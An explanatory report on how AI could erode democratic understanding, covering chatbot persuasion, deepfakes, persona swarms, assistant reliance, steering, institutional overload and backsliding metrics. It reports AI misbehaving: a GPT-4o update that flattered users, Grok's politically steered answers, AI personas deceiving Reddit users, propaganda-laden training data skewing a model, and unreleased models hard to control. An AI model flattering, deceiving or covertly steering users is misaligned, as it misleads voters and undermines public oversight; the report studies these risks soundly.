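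*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A campaign would therefore usually do better by showing an ordinary message to many more people than by perfecting one that few people see.

Repetition could make up for some of the fading. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but build up over several. Suppose the same is true of chatbots. If each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift survives each month, monthly conversations would eventually keep that person between about 7 and 17 points from where they started. This assumes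 that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful.

Each person in these experiments also hears only one side. In a competitive election, an opposing campaign could use its own chatbot, and the two might largely cancel out. A government that had already closed opposition newspapers or could decide what the country's chatbots say would face less of this competition. The results may therefore apply better to a country with a captured media system than to a free election.

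Campaigns are already trying to start such conversations. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, an AI assistant texted undecided voters and offered to answer questions, with the aim of helping the liberal candidate, who won. A Republican strategist said in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that a human almost always writes the first message and AI takes over when somebody replies, so voters who ignore the text never interact with the AI. An assistant that people already consult every day would not depend on voters replying to a text.

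### AI campaigning in the 2026 midterms

It is hard to tell how many campaigns used AI to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In July, OPB reported that experts thought Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats. The strategist who described the texting said AI helps campaigns "do more with less", so campaigns may like it simply because it is cheap.

Campaign spending on AI texts and AI-made advertisements shows that campaigns think them worth buying, but not that they change any votes. An unlabeled AI-made video doesn't necessarily deceive anyone either, since a voter who sees an artificial crowd behind a real candidate may not be misled about anything important. Missing labels could do a different kind of harm by leading voters to think that any political video might be artificial.

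### Disbelieving true evidence

If voters know that any video might be AI-generated, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine one. In the invented country with the three laws, the minister who calls the recording AI-generated only needs people to be unsure whether it is.

This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed in some cases by an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. These denials raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

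The result for video is reassuring but may not last, because the experiments took place before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake. People who believed a recording then might doubt the same recording now. In these experiments, denials could help politicians escape blame for a particular scandal, but they did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

Other research suggests that deepfakes, and warnings about them, can make people trust other news and videos less. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain people trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them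 recognise one but made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested three well-established remedies for misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false statements, but they also made people more sceptical of true ones.

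Warnings are still useful in some settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave participants some protection when a chatbot then tried to change their views. A good warning would make people more careful with a misleading chatbot without making them dismiss one that is telling the truth about a conspiracy theory, which is difficult if they can't tell the two apart.

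These experiments show that individuals sometimes stop believing in evidence under conditions that AI is making more common, but not that a whole society has done so. The political danger is greater if the doubt is selective. Scandals do less damage to either side if everyone doubts every recording equally, but if people doubt only the recordings that embarrass their own party, a government with a majority is better protected than before.

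### Faking public agreement

AI could also mislead people about what everyone else thinks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas on social media, each with a lasting identity and a memory of earlier conversations. The personas would join existing communities and pursue a shared goal, while writing in different styles and continually testing which messages worked. They would be much harder to spot than older networks of fake accounts, which could often be detected because they posted the same text.

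People often judge what is normal or popular from what those around them seem to say, so a swarm could make a view that few people support seem widely shared without having to win any arguments. For instance, it could post as the invented loyal colleagues in the hundred officials' staff forum.

Schroeder and colleagues base their forecast on what current systems can do, not on measurements of a swarm's effect on a population. Parts of what they forecast are already possible. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum under invented identities, including those of a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Users found out only after the researchers had told the moderators. AI could also replace the government employees who write China's fake posts.

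Once people suspect that half the accounts in a forum are artificial, they may stop treating the forum as a guide to public opinion. That would limit what a swarm of fake accounts could achieve, but it would also make it harder for genuine opponents of a government to show how numerous they are. Street crowds, trade union meetings and secret ballots would still be difficult to fake, so a ruler would have more reason to restrict them.

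### Small shifts and growing doubt

The evidence so far supports small shifts in opinion much better than mass conversion. Chatbots can move opinions more than most earlier research on political persuasion would suggest, but most of the effect fades within months, and few people will seek out a political argument with one. Small shifts could decide a very close election, particularly on questions where people have not made up their minds. However, the example of 2020 suggests that a campaign that has to recruit people one at a time might not change even a very close result.

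Experiments have shown more clearly that AI can shift people's beliefs slightly than that it can make them doubt true evidence, but such doubt seems more useful to someone trying to entrench their power. A ruler facing a scandal needs people to hesitate for only a few weeks, so it hardly matters if the doubt later fades. Doubt can also spread without anyone agreeing to talk to an AI. How much it helps a ruler will depend largely on whether judges, officials and journalists share it, and none of these experiments tested them.

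## Reliance on AI assistants and the overloading of institutions

Many people already ask chatbots for help, though few will seek out a political argument with one. The answers can affect how they see politics even when the chatbot isn't arguing for anything. In the invented country with the three laws, a voter who wonders whether the licensing law matters could read three newspapers or ask an AI assistant. The assistant chooses which reports to use and condenses them into an answer, and the voter may never see the reports. Assistants are mainly mediators of information, one of three roles that *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes for AI, along with producer and receiver.

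### Why an assistant differs from one more newspaper

If a newspaper prints something slanted, its rivals can read it and object in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people get an assistant's answers in private, so there is no common place to challenge them. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* that answers about elections can also vary by user. Researchers at MIT who study these answers told her it was too early to say whether chatbots are systematically biased.

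Private answers, like the lawyer's letters to the hundred officials, also do little to help people act together. An assistant could correctly tell every citizen that the three laws form a pattern, and none of them would know that the others had been told.

A company can also change an assistant for all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company had briefly changed the advice that a huge number of people received, and it did not need any editors or journalists to cooperate.

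When many people rely on one assistant, they share its mistakes. Suppose nine judges each follow the advice of a different clerk. Each clerk is right 80 percent of the time, and the clerks' mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the judges will be right 98 percent of the time. If all nine switch to one assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, each judge gets better advice, but the court is wrong 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Real clerks often make the same mistakes, so the actual increase in errors would be smaller.

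### How many people ask, and how often the answers are wrong

Surveys before the American midterm elections of November 2026 differed widely on how many people used AI to learn about the elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey three weeks later in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. About half of adults use chatbots for something. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had looked up election information with AI. AP-NORC's 21 percent includes people who only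 planned to use AI, which may explain part of the gap with Pew's 8 percent.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that put common Google searches to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The testers said they got comparable results on the ordinary website. Another study, described in *Voters Are Turning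 to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), found that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

In the AP-NORC poll, 12 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 5.9 percent of the answers were misleading, roughly 0.7 percent of adults would receive a misleading answer. That is more than the margin in some close elections, but accidental mistakes affect supporters of both parties and would mostly cancel out. They may not cancel out completely, because the chatbots failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

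Assistants can also help voters. The persuasion researcher David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed his choices. Many voters in such an election would otherwise have guessed. Rand warned, however, that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

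### Political steering

Some assistants have already given politically slanted answers because of decisions by the people who run them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. That July, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contested questions.

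People noticed both problems within days, as Simon and Altay would expect. But these cases can't show how common subtle steering is, because nobody would have noticed it.

A government can influence an assistant without access to the company that makes it. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public datasets of Chinese text for training AI. The propaganda was there because China's government had published a great deal while restricting what others could publish. When the researchers trained an open model further on this propaganda, its answers about China's leaders and political institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

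Media capture inside a country could have a similar effect. In the test of seven chatbots, local and regional news outlets supplied 17 percent of citations and national outlets 10.8 percent. If a ruler's friends owned the regional newspapers, as Orbán's did in Hungary, assistants that cited those newspapers would probably pass on their slant.

Many people also turn to assistants when they are trying to be careful. The newsletter Anchor Change reports a poll in which 43 percent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts. Forum AI, which the newsletter's author advises, had experts judge more than 12,500 chatbot responses on news and current events. The experts' complaints included partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets.

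According to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2026 that companies could be committing consumer fraud if they steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". Such a rule could deter hidden steering, but it would also let a government agency decide what counts as ideological. A government that disliked a chatbot's answers could use that power to change them.

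### Handing over the thinking

Yang and colleagues name three main mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's understanding: persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops. Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work, as when people write a shopping list instead of memorizing it. With AI, people can also offload evaluating arguments and making plans.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* applies the idea to beliefs that a person holds mainly because an AI system endorsed them. The 2026 paper distinguishes assisted offloading, in which the person engages with the system's reasons, from automated offloading, in which the person is less involved. It also separates effects on one belief from effects that spread to others. For example, a citizen who accepts an assistant's view that the licensing law is harmless may then dismiss journalists who warn about it as partisans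 and stop believing their reports on other subjects.

Most of the early evidence that offloading weakens people's abilities was correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites research by Gerlich which found that people who often used AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. This could mean AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who find it hard use AI more.

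*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials in which people who had received help from AI gave up more readily and did worse once they had to work without it. Because the trials were randomised, they are good evidence that AI can cause these effects, at least in the short term. But giving up on a task in an experiment is very different from failing to notice, over several years, that a government is capturing the courts.

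Depending on AI assistants is not always a problem. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that everyone already depends on scientists, journalists and other experts, because nobody can master every subject. They worry that people will lose skills and that human experts will stop reviewing what AI systems produce. A voter who can't analyse a licensing law has lost little if media lawyers still can, but if the lawyers lose the ability too, nobody may be able to tell when an assistant gets the law wrong.

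### When AI repeats AI

Feedback loops form when AI systems learn from or cite material that other AI systems helped produce, or when people absorb a system's ideas and feed them back to it. Schaul and Duncan give a recent example in the *Washington Post*, where they analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every American county. The guides were often wrong because the chatbots cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

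A voter who checked such a guide against the website would find that they agreed, and might mistake one source for two. This mistake could become more common. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9 percent of American news articles.

Feedback loops may also narrow the range of ideas in circulation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that AI models produce less varied ideas than people do, and an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. Yang and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform, and say the loops might eventually fragment ideas too. Both could happen at once if people used the same phrases and arguments while personalised assistants reinforced each person's existing views.

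This research measures texts and individuals, so it can't show that any country's public debate has narrowed. Uniformity also wouldn't always help a ruler, because Weingast's two groups need a shared view of what counts as a violation, and a common assistant could help them reach one. The danger is greater when the shared description is wrong, for instance if every popular assistant describes the lower retirement age for judges as a routine efficiency measure.

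### An agency with ten times as many submissions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a loop of input, processing and feedback. AI can flood the input with submissions and slow or distort the processing. It can also make decisions harder for the public to understand and challenge, which weakens the next round of input.

Writing a comment or an appeal takes time, which has long kept the number of submissions to public agencies manageable. Determined people can overwhelm agencies even without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent American election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections.

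Suppose an agency can read 2,000 submissions a month and used to receive that many. Then AI makes submissions much easier to write, and 20,000 arrive each month. If staff read them in order, the queue grows by 18,000 a month. After a year it contains 216,000 submissions, which would take staff nine years to read.

The agency could instead read 2,000 of them at random, which would still give it a good idea of which opinions are common. But suppose one submission comes from a lawyer who noticed a clause that would let the minister cancel a broadcaster's licence without a hearing. The agency would once have been certain to read it, and now has a 10 percent chance. Even if five people pointed out the clause separately, staff would have only a 41 percent chance of reading at least one of their submissions. Overload therefore harms the agency's ability to find rare, important information more than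 its ability to measure common opinions.

AI could also help the agency. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 submissions mention the clause, and a filter picks out 90 percent of those and 9 percent of the rest. Staff would have about 1,816 to read, including 18 that mention the clause. An agency with a good filter could cope, but the filter's designers would have great influence over whose submissions officials read.

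Honest submissions can mislead even officials who have time to read them all. Suppose 8,000 citizens strongly oppose the licensing law and 160,000 mildly support it.

| | Strong opponents | Mild supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of citizens | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Submissions when writing one takes an evening | 1,600 | 400 |
| Submissions when writing one takes a minute | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Opponents' share of submissions falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Officials who still see a submission as a sign of strong feeling would conclude that the public had come to support the law. The new figures are closer to a headcount, so they are better evidence of how many people support it. But the agency can no longer tell from the submissions who cared enough to give up an evening, and those may be the people the law would hurt most.

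Overloaded agencies may respond by charging fees, demanding more complicated forms or selling faster service. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that this favours people with more resources, and that in extreme cases agencies may seek rules that effectively suspend their duty to respond. A government that wanted to hear less from its critics could then use the overload as a justification. Better options include platforms where citizens vote on one another's statements and panels of randomly chosen citizens. These are harder to flood, provided the organisers can verify that participants are real people.

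Who benefits from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In the invented country, the licensing law stays in force while the constitutional court works through its forty thousand submissions, so the backlog helps the government. If the law could not take effect until the court had ruled, the same backlog would hinder the government.

### Private access to stronger models

Public institutions could use AI to keep up, but the most capable systems may not be available to them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. She also reported that some employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that staff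 are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Keeping a dangerous model inside a company could protect the public from people who would misuse it, but it would also give a few people sole use of the best analysis available. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compares AI systems to human workers and imagines some companies growing to the equivalent of ten or a hundred times their size while others stay the same. She says she might not worry if everyone gained equally, but she expects rich people to have much better access and more computing power.

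The Axios report is evidence of a gap in capability, but that doesn't necessarily imply a gap in political understanding. A model that excels at mathematics or hacking may be much worse at predicting which judge will resign. A company that can't control its strongest model can't safely rely on that model's advice. If public models catch up within months, the advantage will be brief, though a few months matter more the faster AI improves.

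Citizens may not need equally good AI to protect themselves. Recognising a plan is often easier than devising one, so a less capable assistant might still notice that three laws form a pattern. It would be much less useful against a plan that depended on private deals or on capabilities that nobody outside the company knew about.

### What remains without control of AI

Some of these harms might belong with power grabs that rely on controlling AI systems rather than with the loss of shared understanding. One test is whether a harm would persist if nobody could secretly steer an AI system or keep the best systems for themselves.

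| Harm | Does it require control of AI? | Who is likely to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makers or governments deliberately bias an assistant | Yes | Whoever controls the assistant |
| A few people have much better analysis than everyone else | Yes, or exclusive access | Those with access |
| Assistants repeat captured or state media | No, control of the media is enough | The government |
| People lose the skill or habit of checking | No | Nobody in particular |
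| AI systems repeat one another's mistakes | No | Nobody in particular |
| Submissions overwhelm institutions | No | Whoever benefits from delay |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly distinguish between risks that come from how companies train their models and risks that would remain no matter how well the models behaved. They put overloaded agencies and the flood of easily produced content in the second category.

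Most of the damage to public understanding would therefore remain even if nobody controlled AI for their own ends. The danger of concentrated power would be much smaller, because most of the remaining harms have no obvious beneficiary. The clearest exception is a government that already controls the media, since it could influence what assistants say without controlling any AI company.

Dependence also makes control of AI more valuable. Suppose a biased assistant changes the votes of 2 percent of the people who rely on it. If 10 percent of voters rely on it, it changes 0.2 percent of votes, and if 80 percent do, it changes 1.6 percent. A society could become dependent without anybody planning it, which would increase what a company or government could gain by taking control later. Wide use of several independent assistants would limit that gain, much as a single small channel that Montesinos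 hadn't bought helped bring down Fujimori. But that channel showed its video to the whole country, whereas an honest assistant would answer one person at a time.

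## Measuring and forecasting a society's capacity to decide

Determining whether AI assistants or captured newspapers have made a country worse at stopping a power grab requires knowing how good it was at this before. This means measuring the country's decision-making capacity, which is its ability to notice a problem, judge it and act on that judgement in time. Four measurements would cover most of it, and the example of the invented country with the three laws suggests a test for each.

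| What to measure | A possible test |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of beliefs | How many citizens know that the prime minister's office now chooses the electoral commissioners |
| Agreement on whom to trust | Whether government and opposition supporters would accept the same laboratory's verdict on the recording |
| Time from warning to action | Months between the first credible warning about the judges' retirement age and the first vote, ruling or protest that could reverse it |
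| Ability to correct mistakes | How often the government withdraws a law after losing in court, or a newspaper retracts a false report |

A society could do well on one of these and badly on the others. Citizens who know exactly what the three laws do may still take years to act because too few of them trust any one court or party.

### What existing measures miss

V-Dem's ratings of deliberation come fairly close to measuring a society's capacity to decide. They cover whether leaders justify their decisions with public reasoning and respect opposition and counterarguments. According to Nord and colleagues, deliberation worsened in 26 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. In the decade to 2000, it had improved in 41 and worsened in nine. But these ratings measure how people argue, not whether arguing leads them to the truth. A parliament could debate a licensing law for weeks,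 with ministers giving polite and detailed reasons, and still miss a clause that lets a minister cancel a licence without a hearing.

Like its media indicators, V-Dem's rating of government disinformation measures what governments do, not what people believe. V-Dem asks experts how often governments spread false or misleading information to their own people on social media. A government could do this constantly and convince hardly anyone, or avoid it and still distract people from bad news with true but trivial stories. The V-Dem Institute's press release *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground* says that disinformation and polarisation "fuel democratic backsliding", but establishing that would take evidence of what people came to believe.

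Average trust in news, as measured by surveys, can hide whether political opponents trust the same sources. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries say they trust the news. In one country, government and opposition supporters trust the same broadcaster equally. In the other, government supporters trust a broadcaster the government controls, and everybody else trusts nothing. Only the first country has a source that could settle an argument between the two sides. High trust would even be a bad sign in a country where the ruler's friends own the newspapers.

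Measuring the time from warning to action requires dated records of events. In its guide to measuring backsliding, the academic project Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends event data for studying how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but warns that such data are hard to combine into comparisons between countries. Researchers would also have to decide which event was the first credible warning, which is much easier in hindsight, once they know which warnings turned out to be right.

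### Whether experts exaggerate the decline of democracy

Most of the evidence about which institutions weaken first comes from expert ratings, which could fall just because the experts have become gloomier. Little and Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), after they looked for decline in facts that take little judgement to record and found few signs of it over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018 made a serious attempt to get round it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

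Little and Meng suspect that growing news coverage of backsliding explains part of the gap between these facts and the ratings. Suppose five experts rate a country's elections 3 out of 4 in 2015. By 2025 the elections haven't changed, but all five experts have read years of alarming reports and now give them a 2. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is harsher than the rest, but it can't easily detect that all of them have become harsher. Little and Meng accept that leaders may also have turned to subtler methods that these facts don't capture.

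In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defended V-Dem, which several of them help to lead. They argue that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved and more than 100 did neither. V-Dem also lets experts revise their old ratings when they add new ones. From 2019 on, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts did so, and they showed no tendency to revise downwards. This second test seems weak, since an expert whose standards have drifted has little reason to revise old ratings.

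Their criticism of Little and Meng's facts is stronger. One of these facts is a seven-point score for competition in parliamentary elections, and the bottom five points all cover cases where the opposition won no seats. A government could badly damage the courts and the press without lowering its score.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, tests for bias in another set of ratings. Most of the researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, a group formed in 2017 that surveys experts about threats to American democracy. They found no sign that experts with more interest in rating democracy were more pessimistic, though they admit that they are themselves an example of the heightened attention that Little and Meng worry about.

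Little and Meng answer their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. They point out that nobody had disputed their central finding about electoral competition, and that no test had directly addressed a bias that changes over time. They also ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues had used observable facts to estimate the scores experts would give. According to Little and Meng, the resulting trend was almost identical to their own, with a decline well within the margin of error.

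Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked roughly half of them about the world before asking about their own country. The order made no significant difference to their views of democracy at home, but it made them slightly more negative about their country's restaurants.

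The experiment is reassuring, but one survey question is a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines. The decline is also small, from 0.41 in 2012 to about 0.37 for the average country on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, so even a slight bias could account for a good part of it.

Some of the disagreement is about how to average countries. Nord and colleagues report that democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. In a commentary printed with the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say some of its conclusions about global decline are overstated. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the liberal democracy index in 2025.

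Even for a single country, indices can differ widely. Pew Research Center compared three ratings of the United States.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The gap is probably due to the heavy weight V-Dem's index gives to checks on the executive, where most of the decline took place. Measurement error doesn't explain it, because V-Dem's plausible range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, and even 0.62 would be a large fall.

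Hungary shows a weakness in both kinds of measure. V-Dem had classed it as an autocracy since 2018, yet voters removed the government in 2026. Counting defeats of ruling parties would not have distinguished whether Fidesz won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 because voters were satisfied or because the rules were unfair. It also would not have shown that Fidesz could be defeated until the party lost in 2026.

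### A pilot index of exposure to AI

A pilot index published in 2026 tries to measure, before the damage happens, how exposed 27 countries are to democratic backsliding made worse by AI. It uses 29 indicators related to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy, grouped under five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, splits within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, with higher scores meaning less exposure.

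The ten highest scores all belong to liberal democracies, partly because the general indicators were included to make authoritarian states score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. The scores leave out both the ways AI might help, such as better fact-checking, and the risk of a head of government controlling AI systems inside the state. Nobody yet knows whether the scores predict anything.

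New Zealand ranks 10th on the ordinary average of the five drivers but 19th on the geometric average, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. A single weak score lowers the geometric average more, and New Zealand's weak score is on polarisation. A country that scores 90 on four drivers and 20 on the fifth has an ordinary average of 76 and a geometric average of about 67. A country that scores 70 on all five gets 70 either way, so the two countries swap places.

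The choice depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which it often can't for decision-making capacity. A society with good newspapers that notices a threat quickly will still not act if it can't agree about the threat. Knutsen and colleagues favour multiplying the components when a high score requires all of them. That would make the geometric ranking the better guide here, but neither ranking deserves much confidence because they cover only 27 countries and use a first set of indicators.

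### Forecasts that someone can check

A probability is of little use unless people can later check the forecaster's accuracy. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus therefore ask questions that a stated source will settle by a stated date. V-Dem's scores could settle questions about democratic decline. Nord and colleagues list a country as becoming more autocratic once its electoral democracy score has fallen by more than 0.1 over several years. Ten countries joined the list in the 2026 report, out of roughly 135 not on it the year before. A forecaster who knew only that a country was not on the list might therefore start with about a 7 percent chance of it joining each year, although some of the ten had begun to decline earlier.

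Forecasters' track records are hard to judge when the event is this rare. Someone who always predicted no decline would be right about 93 percent of the time but would miss every decline. The dispute over expert bias would also apply to forecasts of V-Dem scores, since they are predictions of experts' ratings.

V-Dem's 2026 watchlist included eight countries close to joining its list of countries in decline, among them Portugal, Bulgaria and Vanuatu. The watchlist doesn't include probabilities, and a country is added only after its score has fallen three quarters of the way to the threshold. South Korea was listed as in decline one year and was close to being listed as improving the next. In Marquardt and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of experts expected democracy to decline worldwide over the coming decade, but that doesn't mean the probability of decline is 68 percent.

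Decision-making capacity is harder to forecast, because none of these indices could settle a question about it. Forecasters could estimate the chances of narrower outcomes that are easier to settle, such as whether a constitutional court will rule on a disputed law within twelve months, or whether, six months after a court annuls an election, most supporters of each main party will tell a pollster that the court acted honestly. A few dozen such questions, repeated every year, would be more informative about a country's ability to respond than another rating of its press.

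### How speed and confusion combine

A simple model shows why response time matters. Suppose a ruler takes steps to entrench their power at regular intervals, and nobody opposes those steps until the society can respond. The number of unopposed steps is the response time divided by the interval between steps.

| Time per step | Society responds in 24 months | Confusion doubles this to 48 months |
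| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 3 months | 8 steps | 16 steps |

Suppose that five steps make the ruler impossible to remove. Confusion then decides the outcome only when each step takes between about 5 and 10 months. A ruler who takes a step every 12 months fails even if the public is confused, and one who takes a step every 3 months succeeds even if the public isn't. This fits the moderate view that confusion matters in combination with other advantages, and Hadshar's remark that understanding may matter less when change is very fast.

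The model probably exaggerates the effects of both confusion and speed. Confusion lengthens the time people take to notice and agree, but it doesn't delay a scheduled election. If people spend 12 of the 24 months waiting for an election, doubling the rest gives 36 months and 12 unopposed steps instead of 16. Faster steps may also be easier to notice. Eight laws in two years look much more like a pattern than two do, so a ruler who moves quickly may provoke an earlier response. On the other hand, a court could take longer over each case as cases pile up.

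Rulers already differ greatly in how quickly they weaken democracy. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline as large as the one in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency, most of which happened in 2025, took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán, eight in Serbia and about a decade in India and Turkey. The comparison is rough because points on a democracy index don't count the steps a ruler takes, and because American elections had not deteriorated by the end of 2025.

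AI capabilities are changing quickly too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks kept tripling every year, agents could handle tasks nine times as long by the time a legislature had spent 24 months regulating them. How quickly a government can replace judges depends instead on parliamentary votes and court rules, which AI does not obviously speed up.

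Governments that wait for conclusive evidence have less time to respond and may leave society exposed, but those that act too early can lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Annual ratings are of limited help because they lag behind events. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, and its 2026 report came out in March, so a change made in January 2025 took about 14 months to appear. By then, a ruler taking a step every three months would have taken four more.

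## Whether damaged public understanding recovers

Confusion helps a ruler entrench their power only if it lasts until the ruler has removed the checks on that power. If people usually recovered their understanding within a year or two, most rulers would not have enough time. If confusion causes more confusion, a society might never recover. Forethought argued in its 2026 article that public understanding could become much worse than it has ever been, or much better, and that AI makes both outcomes more plausible than before.

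### How understanding can feed on itself

People use the information they already have to decide what to trust next, so good information helps them recognise a better newspaper or AI assistant and switch to it. Someone with poor information is more likely to pick a bad one, which makes the next choice worse too. Forethought sees the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good understanding reinforcing itself. Its examples of poor understanding reinforcing itself are cults that make members cut off relatives who question the group, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. But cults exist within societies where most people reject their beliefs, so they are weak evidence that a whole country could become trapped in the same way.

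AI adds further feedback loops. AI systems learn from one another's output, and they also influence what users expect of later systems, and therefore what companies can sell. Users accustomed to flattery, for example, may not want an assistant that corrects them.

Forethought identifies two things that slow these loops. The first is that changing public understanding takes work in either direction. People who want to distort it find fewer willing helpers as opposition grows, and people have little reason to protect public debate while it is going well. The second is that people adapt. Those who discover that a source has misled them stop trusting it and find new ways to check claims, while deceivers respond to a more careful public by becoming subtler.

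AI could weaken the first brake by doing the helpers' work, and the second by changing what people read faster than they can adapt. The damage could then grow even if both brakes still partly worked. Nobody knows the real rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose public understanding has fallen below normal, and each year the loops widen the gap by 20 percent and the brakes then remove 30 percent of it. The gap shrinks by 16 percent a year and halves in about four years. If AI raised the widening to 40 percent and cut the removal to 20 percent, the gap would instead grow by 12 percent a year and double in about six years.

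AI could also help limit the damage to public understanding. A commenter on Forethought's article pointed out that much of the work of establishing what is true is clerical, such as tracing a claim to its origin or collecting the best arguments against it. AI can do far more of this than people can. However, the commenter thought that getting people to care about accuracy might be the larger task.

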